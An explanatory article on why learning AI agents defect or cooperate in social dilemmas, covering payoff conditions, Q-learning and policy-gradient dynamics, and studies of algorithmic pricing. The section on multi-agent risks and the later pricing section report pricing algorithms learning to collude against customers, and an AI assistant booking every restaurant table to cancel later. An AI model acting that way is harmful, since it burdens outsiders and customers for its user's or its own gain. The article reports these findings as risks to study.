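# Why learning AI agents fail to cooperate in social dilemmas

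## Social dilemmas and learning agents

In a social dilemma, each party gains by choosing selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) gives climate change as an example. Each nation causes only a small part of the warming, so each has an incentive to leave emissions cuts to others, and if every nation does this, the warming continues. Economists, psychologists and biologists have studied social dilemmas for decades, mostly with people in mind. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have also placed learning programs in them. The programs cooperate under some conditions, but they often settle on the selfish choice. They betray each other in simple games, fight over scarce resources, or use up a supply they share.

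Explaining the difference requires some game theory to describe the incentives and some reinforcement learning to describe how a program changes its behaviour in response to reward.

### Four payoffs and three games

The simplest model has two players who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). A matrix game is a table that lists what each player gets for every combination of choices. If the game treats both players alike, four numbers fill the table:

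- R, the reward each player gets when both cooperate
- T, the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator
- S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector
- P, the punishment each player gets when both defect

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a matrix game as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

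1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to being the lone cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both: there is some reason to defect.

The two parts of the last condition are called greed and fear. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, T − R. Fear is the loss a player avoids by not cooperating with a defector, P − S. As the sociological paper *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes explicit, both words refer only to differences between payoffs, so they also apply to games played by programs with no emotions.

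Three games show the possible combinations. In each table the row player's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
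| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Swerving is cooperation, and the worst outcome comes when neither swerves. The game involves greed, since a driver gains by going straight when the other swerves (4 > 3), but no fear, since it is better to swerve when the other goes straight. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and either can leave to catch a hare alone. Greed is absent because nobody gains by deserting a loyal partner, but there is fear, since a hunter who doubts the other has reason to go after the hare.

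The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor questions two suspects separately and offers each one freedom if he confesses and the other stays silent. If both confess, they serve moderate sentences; if both stay silent, they serve only token ones. Staying silent is the cooperative move. From here on, the standard example is the version above, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

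### One round

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other player cooperates, a player scores 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the scores are 1 and 0. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating scores 3q on average and defecting scores 3q + 1. Defecting is better by exactly one point whatever q is, so no information about the other player could make cooperating the better choice. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, and it gives each player 1 point when both could have had 3. This is a cooperation failure, meaning an outcome that leaves every agent worse off than another outcome they could have reached together.

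A player needs to know only its own payoffs to end up defecting. It does not need to know the other player's payoffs or whether the other player is rational. This is one reason to expect a simple learning program to learn to defect too.

The other two games, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, leave more room for cooperation. In the equilibria of Chicken where neither player randomises, one player swerves and the other drives on, so the players have to settle who gives way. The Stag Hunt has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate and another in which both defect. With the payoffs above, a hunter should go for the stag only if they believe their partner is more likely than not to do the same.

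### Many rounds

Repetition gives the players something to lose. A player who defects today may face defection tomorrow, and this can outweigh the one-point gain.

Repeating the game does not help if both players know exactly when it ends. In the last round, there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Their behaviour in the round before cannot then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general result that if a single round has only one Nash equilibrium, players who choose rationally at every point will play it in every round of a game of fixed length. People often cooperate until close to the end, so the result describes ideal reasoners better than human subjects.

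Cooperation becomes possible in theory when there is always some chance, γ, of another round. Mathematically, γ acts as a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now.

Two strategies recur in this literature:

- **Tit-for-tat** cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move.
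- **Grim trigger** cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever.

Tit-for-tat became famous through two tournaments of computer programs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It won both, the second against programs whose designers knew the results of the first. Its reputation has since slipped. It came fourteenth out of fifty in a close replica of Axelrod's tournament held in the 2000s, and how well any strategy does depends heavily on which others enter.

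Grim trigger is a poor competitor, since a single accident ends cooperation for good, but its harshness makes it easy to analyse. Suppose the other player follows it. Cooperating in every round earns R each time, and the discounted total is

R + γR + γ²R + … = R / (1 − γ).

Defecting earns T once and then P in every later round:

T + γP / (1 − γ).

Cooperation is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives R ≥ (1 − γ)T + γP, and rearranging gives the threshold

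γ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the standard example this is (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3, so two grim-trigger players have no reason to defect if the chance of another round is at least one in three. With these payoffs, the same chance is also enough for tit-for-tat.

This low threshold should raise some suspicion, because the formula assumes that the other player will cooperate and therefore leaves out the sucker's payoff S. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres, 2023) drops that assumption. If the other player follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects, the condition for the standard payoffs becomes γ ≥ 1 / (1 + 2p). The threshold is 1/3 as before when p = 1, but it rises to 1/2 when p = 1/2 and to 5/6 when p = 1/10. In the paper's laboratory experiments with human subjects, raising S increased cooperation whether or not the players could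 talk to each other first, although S should have made no difference if they had been certain of each other's cooperation.

Clearing the threshold does not guarantee cooperation. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, however long the game lasts, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that if both players are patient enough, almost any rate of mutual cooperation, from none to all, can occur in equilibrium under some pair of strategies. Cooperation is therefore only one of many possible outcomes of the repeated game, and which equilibrium two learning programs reach depends on how they learn.

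### Larger groups

Two kinds of dilemma involve more than two parties. One is the public goods game, in which each player can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, including those who give nothing. Suppose four players hold 10 units each, and the organiser doubles whatever they put in and divides it equally. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 20 units, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. But each unit contributed returns only half a unit to the player who gave it, so if one player gives nothing while the others give everything, that player ends up with 25 and the others with 15. The dilemma arises whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players.

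A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, is a stock that many can draw on, that is hard to fence off, and that shrinks with use. Defection here means taking too much. The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the classic account in 1968 and called it "the tragedy of the commons." A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the income from it but shares the damage to the pasture with everyone else, so every herdsman keeps adding cows. Because a living stock regrows, the outcome depends on how much the users leave for later as well as how much they take now.

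### How a program learns to act

A reinforcement learner starts without knowing which actions are good. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time, with later rewards weighted down by the discount factor. Leibo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, at which a reward a hundred steps away still counts for more than a third as much as an immediate one. If an agent discounted the rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma at the same rate, its discount factor would be far above the grim-trigger threshold, and impatience would not explain a decision to defect.

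Many learners use Q-values, which are running estimates of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. For an agent in the standard game with a discount factor of 0.9, facing a grim-trigger player that it has not yet betrayed, the correct Q-value is 3 / 0.1 = 30 for cooperating and 4 + 0.9 / 0.1 = 13 for defecting. The agent has to learn these values from experience, by moving each estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. The first thing it experiences is that defecting earns a reward of 4 and cooperating earns 3.

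To build good estimates, the agent must sometimes try actions that look inferior, which is called exploration. A common method is to act at random with some small probability and otherwise take the action with the highest Q-value. Leibo and colleagues began with fully random behaviour and reduced the share of random actions to 10% during training. With only two actions available, an agent that explores at that rate and otherwise cooperates will still defect about once in twenty rounds. A tit-for-tat partner responds to a defection by defecting once, while a grim-trigger partner never cooperates again.

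An agent's observations also limit which strategies it can use. Tit-for-tat requires a record of the previous round. A policy with no access to the past cannot reward or punish the other player's earlier moves, so two such policies are in effect playing the one-round game repeatedly.

Matrix games are limited because cooperation in them is a single move, whereas in most real dilemmas it is a way of behaving over time. Leibo and colleagues therefore define a sequential social dilemma as a game of many steps in which whole policies count as cooperative or defecting, and the long-run payoffs of those policies satisfy the four conditions above. The best-known example is their fruit-gathering game, in which agents can remove each other from play.

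### When the environment is another learner

The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, which does not hold when a second agent is also learning. Under fixed rules, the same action in the same state may lead to different results by chance, but the odds stay the same, so more experience brings better estimates.

Suppose an agent's partner in the Stag Hunt hunts the stag 90% of the time. Cooperating then gives an average reward of 3.6 and defecting gives 2.8, so the agent correctly learns to cooperate. But the partner is learning too, and comes to hunt the stag only 10% of the time. Now cooperating gives 0.4 and defecting gives 1.2. The agent's policy is now wrong, although neither the policy nor the rules of the game have changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected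 return can change when other agents update their policies, even if its own stays fixed. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

Collecting more data does not average out the changes in an agent's environment as it would ordinary noise, because they come from the structured learning of the other agents, as the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses. Those agents are adapting partly to the agent itself, so each may keep adjusting to the other in an endless cycle. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats this possibility as a central difficulty of the field.

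The simplest response is to ignore the problem through independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment and does not model their learning. Such agents are not mathematically guaranteed to settle on a stable policy, but another survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), reports that they often perform acceptably in practice. Leibo and colleagues chose independent learners deliberately because they wanted to study the social effects of a given learning rule, not design a better one. Their agents steadily discard old experience, which lets their estimates follow the partner's recent behaviour.

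Non-stationarity does not explain every failure to cooperate. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, changes in the partner's behaviour raise or lower the average payoffs of cooperation and defection together, and defection stays one point ahead throughout. The payoffs therefore favour defection, although the partner's changes do make learning unstable. Independent learning adds a further handicap in the repeated game, because an agent that treats its partner as part of the environment ignores how its own behaviour affects what the partner learns to do later.

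### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups of AI agents can fail in ways other than defecting in a social dilemma. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure based on the agents' goals and whether humans want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal and still fail to act together. In one demonstration, researchers trained one language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, even though neither had anything to gain from blocking an ambulance. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

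Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome among agents with differing goals that could be improved for some without making anyone worse off. Conflict in this sense need not involve hostility, so an overfished lake counts as well as a war. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is another example. The Stag Hunt is a borderline case because the same outcome is best for both hunters, but a hunter who deserts still does better than the partner left behind.

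Collusion is cooperation at the expense of outsiders. Two shops that both keep their prices high are cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their customers pay more as a result. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and the researchers saw the results as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. A method that makes learning agents more cooperative is therefore not necessarily good for everyone else.

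Progress in AI also affects the three differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But greater ability may make conflict worse, because it also removes practical obstacles to selfish behaviour. Their example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later where to eat and cancel the rest.

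## How Q-learning agents reach defection or cooperation

Much of the exact theory about learning programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma concerns Q-learning, the method of running estimates introduced above. Two Q-learners that play the game repeatedly may settle into defection or cooperation, or switch between the two indefinitely. The outcome depends on the payoffs, how the agents explore, how fast they revise their estimates, and whether they remember the previous round.

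### The update rule

A Q-learner keeps a table with one estimate for each action in each state. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is the highest estimate for any action a′ in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves. At α = 1, the latest result replaces the old estimate. Every other entry stays the same, even if it is out of date.

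Suppose two agents, A and B, each remember one round. The state is the pair of moves they last made, so each agent has four states, two actions and eight estimates. The learning rate α is 0.1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and both agents have just cooperated. In that state A's estimates are 20 for cooperating and 18 for defecting, so it cooperates. B does the same, so A earns 3 and the state doesn't change. A's reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, which raises its estimate for cooperating from 20 to 20.1. If A had defected, it would have earned 4 and moved to a state where its best estimate is, say, 12. The total would have been 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8, and the estimate for defecting would have fallen from 18 to 17.68 despite the higher immediate reward, because remembering the last round lets A account for what follows a defection.

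An agent without memory is always in the same state. Its move cannot change the next state, so the future term drops out and the rule becomes Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + αr. The table below shows two such agents playing the standard game with α = 0.5. Both start with estimates of 2.5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, and agent A randomly explores in round 2.

| Round | A's move, B's move | Rewards | A's estimates afterwards (C, D) | B's estimates afterwards (C, D) |
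|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | 2.75, 2 | 2.75, 2 |
| 2 | D, C | 4, 0 | 2.75, 3 | 1.38, 2 |
| 3 | D, D | 1, 1 | 2.75, 2 | 1.38, 1.5 |
| 4 | C, D | 0, 4 | 1.38, 2 | 1.38, 2.75 |

After round 3, A is ready to cooperate again but B is not, so A gets 0. If neither agent explores again, each will try cooperation once more, at different times, and get 0, which lowers both agents' estimates for cooperating to about 0.7. Mutual defection gives each agent 1, so both defect from then on.

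### Early experiments and an argument for defection

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran some of the first experiments of this kind. They varied how many past rounds an agent could see, how long it explored, and whether it stored its estimates in a lookup table or in a recurrent neural network, which can in theory retain information from any earlier round. Every learner found the optimal way to play against tit-for-tat, but all of them had difficulty against another learner, because that opponent kept changing and had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. Agents with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning*, report that the agents without memory always learned to defect.

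There is an argument that memoryless Q-learners can only converge to mutual defection. Once two such agents have converged and stopped changing their behaviour, each faces a fixed environment, since only the other's learning made it non-stationary. In a fixed environment, Q-learning finds the best available policy, given enough exploration and a suitably declining learning rate. Each agent must therefore be playing a best response to the other, so their policies form a Nash equilibrium. For agents without memory, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection in every round, as in the one-round game.

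Waltman and Kaymak had reason to doubt this because, in their earlier simulations of firms choosing how much to produce, Q-learners had partly learned to cooperate by holding output down. The researchers went back to the Prisoner's Dilemma to find out how that was possible.

### Cooperation without memory

To simplify the analysis, the proof assumes that the agents have no memory, that the learning rate α is 1, and that the exploration rate approaches zero. With α = 1, an agent's estimate for an action is what it earned the last time it took that action.

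The agents use Boltzmann exploration, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. At low temperatures, an agent picks the action with the lower estimate of two with a probability of about exp(−gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between the estimates. Agents therefore pick an action that looks much worse far less often than one that looks slightly worse.

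Under these assumptions, Waltman and Kaymak proved that play converges to mutual cooperation if

R − P > 2(P − S)

and to mutual defection if the left side is smaller. With T = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, the right side is 2. If R = 3.5 the left side is 2.5 and the agents learn to cooperate. If R = 2.5 it is 1.5 and they learn to defect. The standard game, with R = 3, lies exactly on the boundary.

The condition comes from comparing how easily the pair leaves cooperation with how easily it leaves defection. Take R = 3.5 and suppose both agents are cooperating. Each has an estimate of 3.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, the second left over from a time when both defected. A single exploratory defection ruins this in four rounds:

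1. A defects and earns 4, while B earns 0. Both now rate defection higher.
2. Both defect and earn 1. A's estimate for defecting falls back to 1, below its 3.5 for cooperating.
3. A returns to cooperation, but B still defects, so A earns 0.
4. Both defect. Each now has an estimate of 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

Returning to cooperation is harder. An agent that cooperates alone earns 0, which confirms its low estimate of cooperation's value. The agents start to prefer cooperation only if both try it in the same round and earn 3.5 each.

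So it takes one mistake to leave cooperation and two simultaneous mistakes to leave defection. An agent that is cooperating expects a mistake to lose it R − P, so it makes one with a probability of about exp(−(R − P)/τ). An agent that is defecting expects to lose P − S, so both agents make the mistake at once with a probability of about exp(−2(P − S)/τ). As τ approaches zero, the agents therefore cooperate almost all the time if R − P is greater than 2(P − S), and defect almost all the time if it is smaller. In the standard game the two are equal. Since either agent's mistake can end cooperation, the agents are twice as likely to leave cooperation in a given round as to leave defection, and they cooperate a third of the time.

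T does not appear in the condition. An agent that defects against a cooperator records an estimate of T, but the next round of mutual defection overwrites it. The result therefore depends on fear (P − S) but not on greed (T − R), whereas the grim-trigger threshold depends on greed.

These agents have settled on mutual cooperation even though it is not a Nash equilibrium, since defecting on a cooperator still earns a higher reward than cooperating. The argument for defection fails because the partner's behaviour does not stay fixed while the agent explores. Each agent estimates the value of defecting at 1, which is far too low as long as its partner cooperates. But the agent almost never defects to test this estimate, and when it does, defecting changes the partner's behaviour.

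Whether the agents reach defection or cooperation depends on how they explore. An ε-greedy agent, the kind described earlier, acts at random with a fixed probability ε, however bad the alternative looks. It takes one random move to leave cooperation, with probability of order ε, but two to leave defection, with probability of order ε². When ε is tiny, leaving cooperation is therefore far more likely than leaving defection, and Waltman and Kaymak proved that such agents converge to defection whatever the payoffs.

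They then relaxed the assumptions in simulations of 500,000 rounds, with exploration that started high and gradually fell toward zero. The table gives the number of runs out of 50 in which both agents cooperated in the last round, with T = 10 and S = 0.

| Payoffs | Prediction for Boltzmann, α = 1 | Boltzmann, α = 1 | Boltzmann, α = 0.05 | ε-greedy, α = 1 | ε-greedy, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
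| R = 9, P = 1 | Cooperation | 50 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| R = 9, P = 2 | Cooperation | 49 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| R = 6, P = 2 | Boundary | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R = 6, P = 3 | Defection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 1 the predictions match the results well. Slower learning made cooperation harder for the Boltzmann agents and easier for the ε-greedy ones, which cooperated in 48 of 50 runs with the most favourable payoffs. The theorem about ε-greedy agents is therefore of little use for predicting how slow learners behave, and most applications use slow learners.

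### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how slow ε-greedy learners can cooperate without memory. In their game, two players each hold $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Each earns 2g if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, that player gets g and the other gets 2 + g. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma for every g in that range, and at g = 1.5, doubling each payoff and subtracting 3 gives the standard game.

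In simulations with α = 0.05 and 10% exploration, the agents settled on defection only when g was low. At higher values of g, they cooperated most of the time, with irregular spells of defection. These spells begin when both agents are cooperating and one occasionally defects while exploring. Defecting against a cooperator earns a high reward, so the estimate for defecting slowly rises until one agent switches, and the other soon follows. Once both defect, they earn little, and the estimate for defecting drops quickly. The estimate for cooperating hardly changes because the agents rarely cooperate during this phase, so it still reflects what they earned when both cooperated. Defection soon looks worse, and both agents return to cooperation at nearly the same time.

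The learning rate determines how quickly new outcomes change the old estimate. In the four-round example above, with α = 0.5, one unreciprocated attempt at cooperation halved the estimate. With α = 0.05, the same attempt would lower an estimate of 3 only to 2.85, leaving time for the partner to start cooperating.

Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism "spontaneous coupling". The agents explore independently, but their errors become correlated because each agent's payoffs depend on what the other is doing. Using a continuous-time approximation in which both agents start with the same estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza proved that partial cooperation can persist only if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). For the standard game, this limit is about 0.42, well above the rates people normally use. Below the limit, some starting estimates still lead to permanent defection, while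 the others lead to a mixture in which the agents cooperate at least half the time.

The coupling disappears if the agents update both estimates equally fast, for example because they see after each round what the action they didn't take would have earned. They then learn to defect. The extra information leaves them worse off because it removes the error that sustained their cooperation.

Q-learning agents can also defect for long periods. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, describes "Q-traps", phases in which both agents mostly defect and can escape only by experimenting with cooperation at the same time. Waltman and Kaymak found the same obstacle. Random shocks to payoffs make escape harder, especially if each agent experiences its own shocks, because the agents are then less able to move together. Compte also considers designers who can bias their agents towards one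 action, and finds that each may gain by favouring cooperation, because the bias shortens the traps.

### One step of memory

An agent that remembers the last round can base its move on what the other agent did, so cooperation can be an equilibrium. There are sixteen ways to assign a fixed move to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) checked which of these strategies are best responses to themselves after every possible history. Except at special payoff values, only three qualify: always defect, grim trigger and a strategy called Pavlov.

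Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good payoff (T or R) and switches after a bad one (P or S). It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. The table shows each strategy's next move. It also includes lose-shift, which is not an equilibrium but is relevant below.

| Own move, other's move last round | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
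|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat fails the test. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting forever. Either could do better by not retaliating once, which would restore mutual cooperation.

Two Pavlov players recover by themselves. Suppose A defects while both are cooperating. A earns T and stays with defection, while B earns S and switches to it. In the next round both defect and earn P, so both switch, and cooperation resumes. The defection therefore brings A a payoff of T followed by P, in place of R followed by R, and everything afterwards is the same. Cooperating is at least as good if

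R + γR ≥ T + γP, or γ ≥ (T − R) / (R − P).

In the standard game, the threshold for Pavlov is (4 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 1/2. The threshold for grim trigger is only 1/3, because it punishes defection forever, while Pavlov punishes it for a single round.

Always defecting remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, so learners will not necessarily find Pavlov. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) proves that they can learn it, even if they begin by always defecting. The proof requires "optimistic" starting values, which are higher estimates for cooperating than the agents' experience of defection would justify.

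The standard game with γ = 0.6 shows how this works. Permanent mutual defection is worth 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 and permanent cooperation 3 / 0.4 = 7.5. Suppose that after mutual defection the estimates start at 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, and after mutual cooperation at 6 and 5. The agents defect in every state to begin with, and then pass through three phases:

1. Both defect in every round, and the estimate for doing so falls from 4 towards its true value of 2.5. When it drops below 3, the agents start to cooperate after mutual defection. They have reached lose-shift.
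2. They now alternate, cooperating together in one round and defecting together in the next. Defecting after mutual cooperation is worth about 4.4 under this pattern, and its estimate falls from 6 towards that value. When it drops below 5, the agents start to cooperate after mutual cooperation too. They have reached Pavlov.
3. They cooperate in every round, and the estimate for doing so climbs from 5 towards 7.5.

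Lower starting values stop the process early. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection starts below 2.5, defection never looks worse than cooperation, so the agents keep defecting. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation starts below 4.4, they keep alternating.

Bertrand and colleagues also proved that the agents reach lose-shift or Pavlov with high probability when they explore a little and learn slowly enough. In their simulations, cooperation disappeared at an exploration rate of 0.2. They also tested a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network instead of a table. They trained it first against a random opponent, which taught it to defect, and then against itself. It too ended up playing Pavlov.

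### Two tables instead of one

These proofs assume a strong form of self-play, in which both players act from a single shared Q-table. When the highest-valued action in the table changes, it changes for both players in the same round. With separate tables, one agent would usually be the first to try cooperating after mutual defection. It would earn 0 and lower its estimate of the value of cooperating, as lone cooperators do in the memoryless case. The shared table removes this main obstacle to leaving defection, but firms or laboratories that train their agents independently have no shared table. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time while moving among several strategies.

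In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) directly study agents with separate Q-tables. The agents remember one round and never stop exploring, so they never settle permanently on one strategy, and the useful measure is the share of time they spend in each. To predict this share, they compare how easily random fluctuations can dislodge the agents from Pavlov and from always defecting. An equilibrium is fragile if an agent's value estimates for cooperating and defecting are close together in some state, because a small error is then enough to reverse its choice.

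With almost no exploration in the standard game, the value of cooperating under Pavlov exceeds that of defecting by 2γ − 1 in the most vulnerable states. Under mutual defection, the value of defecting exceeds that of cooperating by P − S = 1. Since 2γ − 1 is less than 1 for every discount factor γ below 1, mutual defection is always more robust than Pavlov. Separate learners should therefore spend most of their time defecting, however patient they are, even though Pavlov is an equilibrium from γ = 1/2 upwards. Raising R to 3.5 should make cooperation dominate for γ above 0.6 with almost no exploration, and above about 0.77 with 10% exploration.

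Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. It predicted very accurately whether mutual defection would take up most of the rounds. It was less accurate about mutual cooperation, because near the boundary the agents also spend a good deal of time exploiting each other in turn. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared.

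### When the players set prices

Many of these results come from economists, who want to know whether pricing programs will learn to keep prices high. For rival shops, defecting means undercutting each other, and customers pay more when neither shop undercuts. A computer scientist may therefore see successful cooperation in an outcome that an economist calls collusion.

Some economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts them. The cycles of memoryless learners do not qualify, because those agents cannot respond to a rival's last move. The Pavlov strategy, however, does include a punishment. The distinction matters legally because a regulator may treat high prices sustained by threats as a cartel and accidentally high prices as a software flaw.

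The best-known evidence for punishment is a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and three colleagues. Their Q-learners chose among 15 prices, using both firms' last prices as input, and learned to charge well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a round, its rival cut its price too, and then both prices recovered.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. Average prices ended about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and in 98% of pairs prices recovered after a forced cut. But in 960 pairs, a forced price increase provoked the same drop in the rival's price as a cut did, which suggests that the drop is not a punishment for undercutting. A punishment rule could in theory react to any departure from the agreed price, so Lopes de Moraes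 and De Losso also calculated the most profitable way to deviate from each partner's learned strategy. This deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average, and in all but one pair at least one agent could have gained from it. The apparent punishment makes a one-round price cut unprofitable in 92% of pairs but does not deter a better-planned deviation. High prices last because the agents never discover the more profitable deviations, much as Waltman and Kaymak's agents never learn what defection would earn.

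The high prices also depend on which agents are paired. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped all learning and paired agents from different training runs, the markup over competitive prices fell by 80%. Pairing different kinds of agents has a similar effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents reached sustained high prices after 195 rounds on average, but a language-model agent paired with a Q-learner never did in runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

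Theory nevertheless gives some reason to expect collusion among agents that keep learning together. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) analyzes firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. It identifies conditions under which only collusive outcomes persist as exploration becomes rare, with profits close to a monopolist's when the firms are alike.

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, and the German petrol study mentioned earlier is the main example. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) had no record of which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available. Because stations might adopt software for reasons connected with their profits, the researchers used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to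 isolate the software's effect.

Margins rose after adoption only at stations that had competitors, by 9% in Assad's working-paper version. In markets with two stations, margins rose by the 28% already mentioned where both had adopted, and did not change where only one had. Software that only predicted demand better should also have helped a station with no rivals, or the only adopter of two, so the pattern suggests that the programs weakened competition between stations.

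It does not show how they did so. The researchers observed prices but not the programs, which may have worked quite differently from the Q-learners in simulations. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems. If rival stations relied on the same supplier, the higher margins could be due either to a shared design or to what separate programs learned about each other.

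## Why gradient learners defect, and learning rules that anticipate the other agent

Q-learners sometimes cooperate because they underestimate what defection would earn. Many neural-network agents, including language models trained by reinforcement learning, instead use policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents usually learn to defect. Researchers have responded with opponent shaping, a family of learning rules that take into account how an agent's behaviour changes what the other agent learns.

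A policy depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, such as the weights of a neural network or, in a simple game, sometimes just the probability of cooperating. A policy-gradient learner works out how its expected return would change if it moved each parameter slightly and everything else, including the other agent's policy, stayed fixed. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that raises the return. If it can't calculate these effects exactly, it estimates them from play, making actions more likely when they are followed by better returns than usual.

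### Why the gradient points to defection

Work on opponent shaping often uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Their average payoffs per round are

V₁ = −2 − p + 2q

V₂ = −2 − q + 2p.

Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by exactly 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. The slope of V₁ with respect to p is therefore −1 everywhere, so agent 1 always learns to cooperate less, and so does agent 2.

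If both agents start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, each earns −1.5 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, each lowers its probability to 0.4, which would raise its own payoff by 0.1 if the other agent didn't change. But the other agent's step lowers that payoff by 0.2, so both drop to −1.6. After five steps, neither cooperates and both earn −2.

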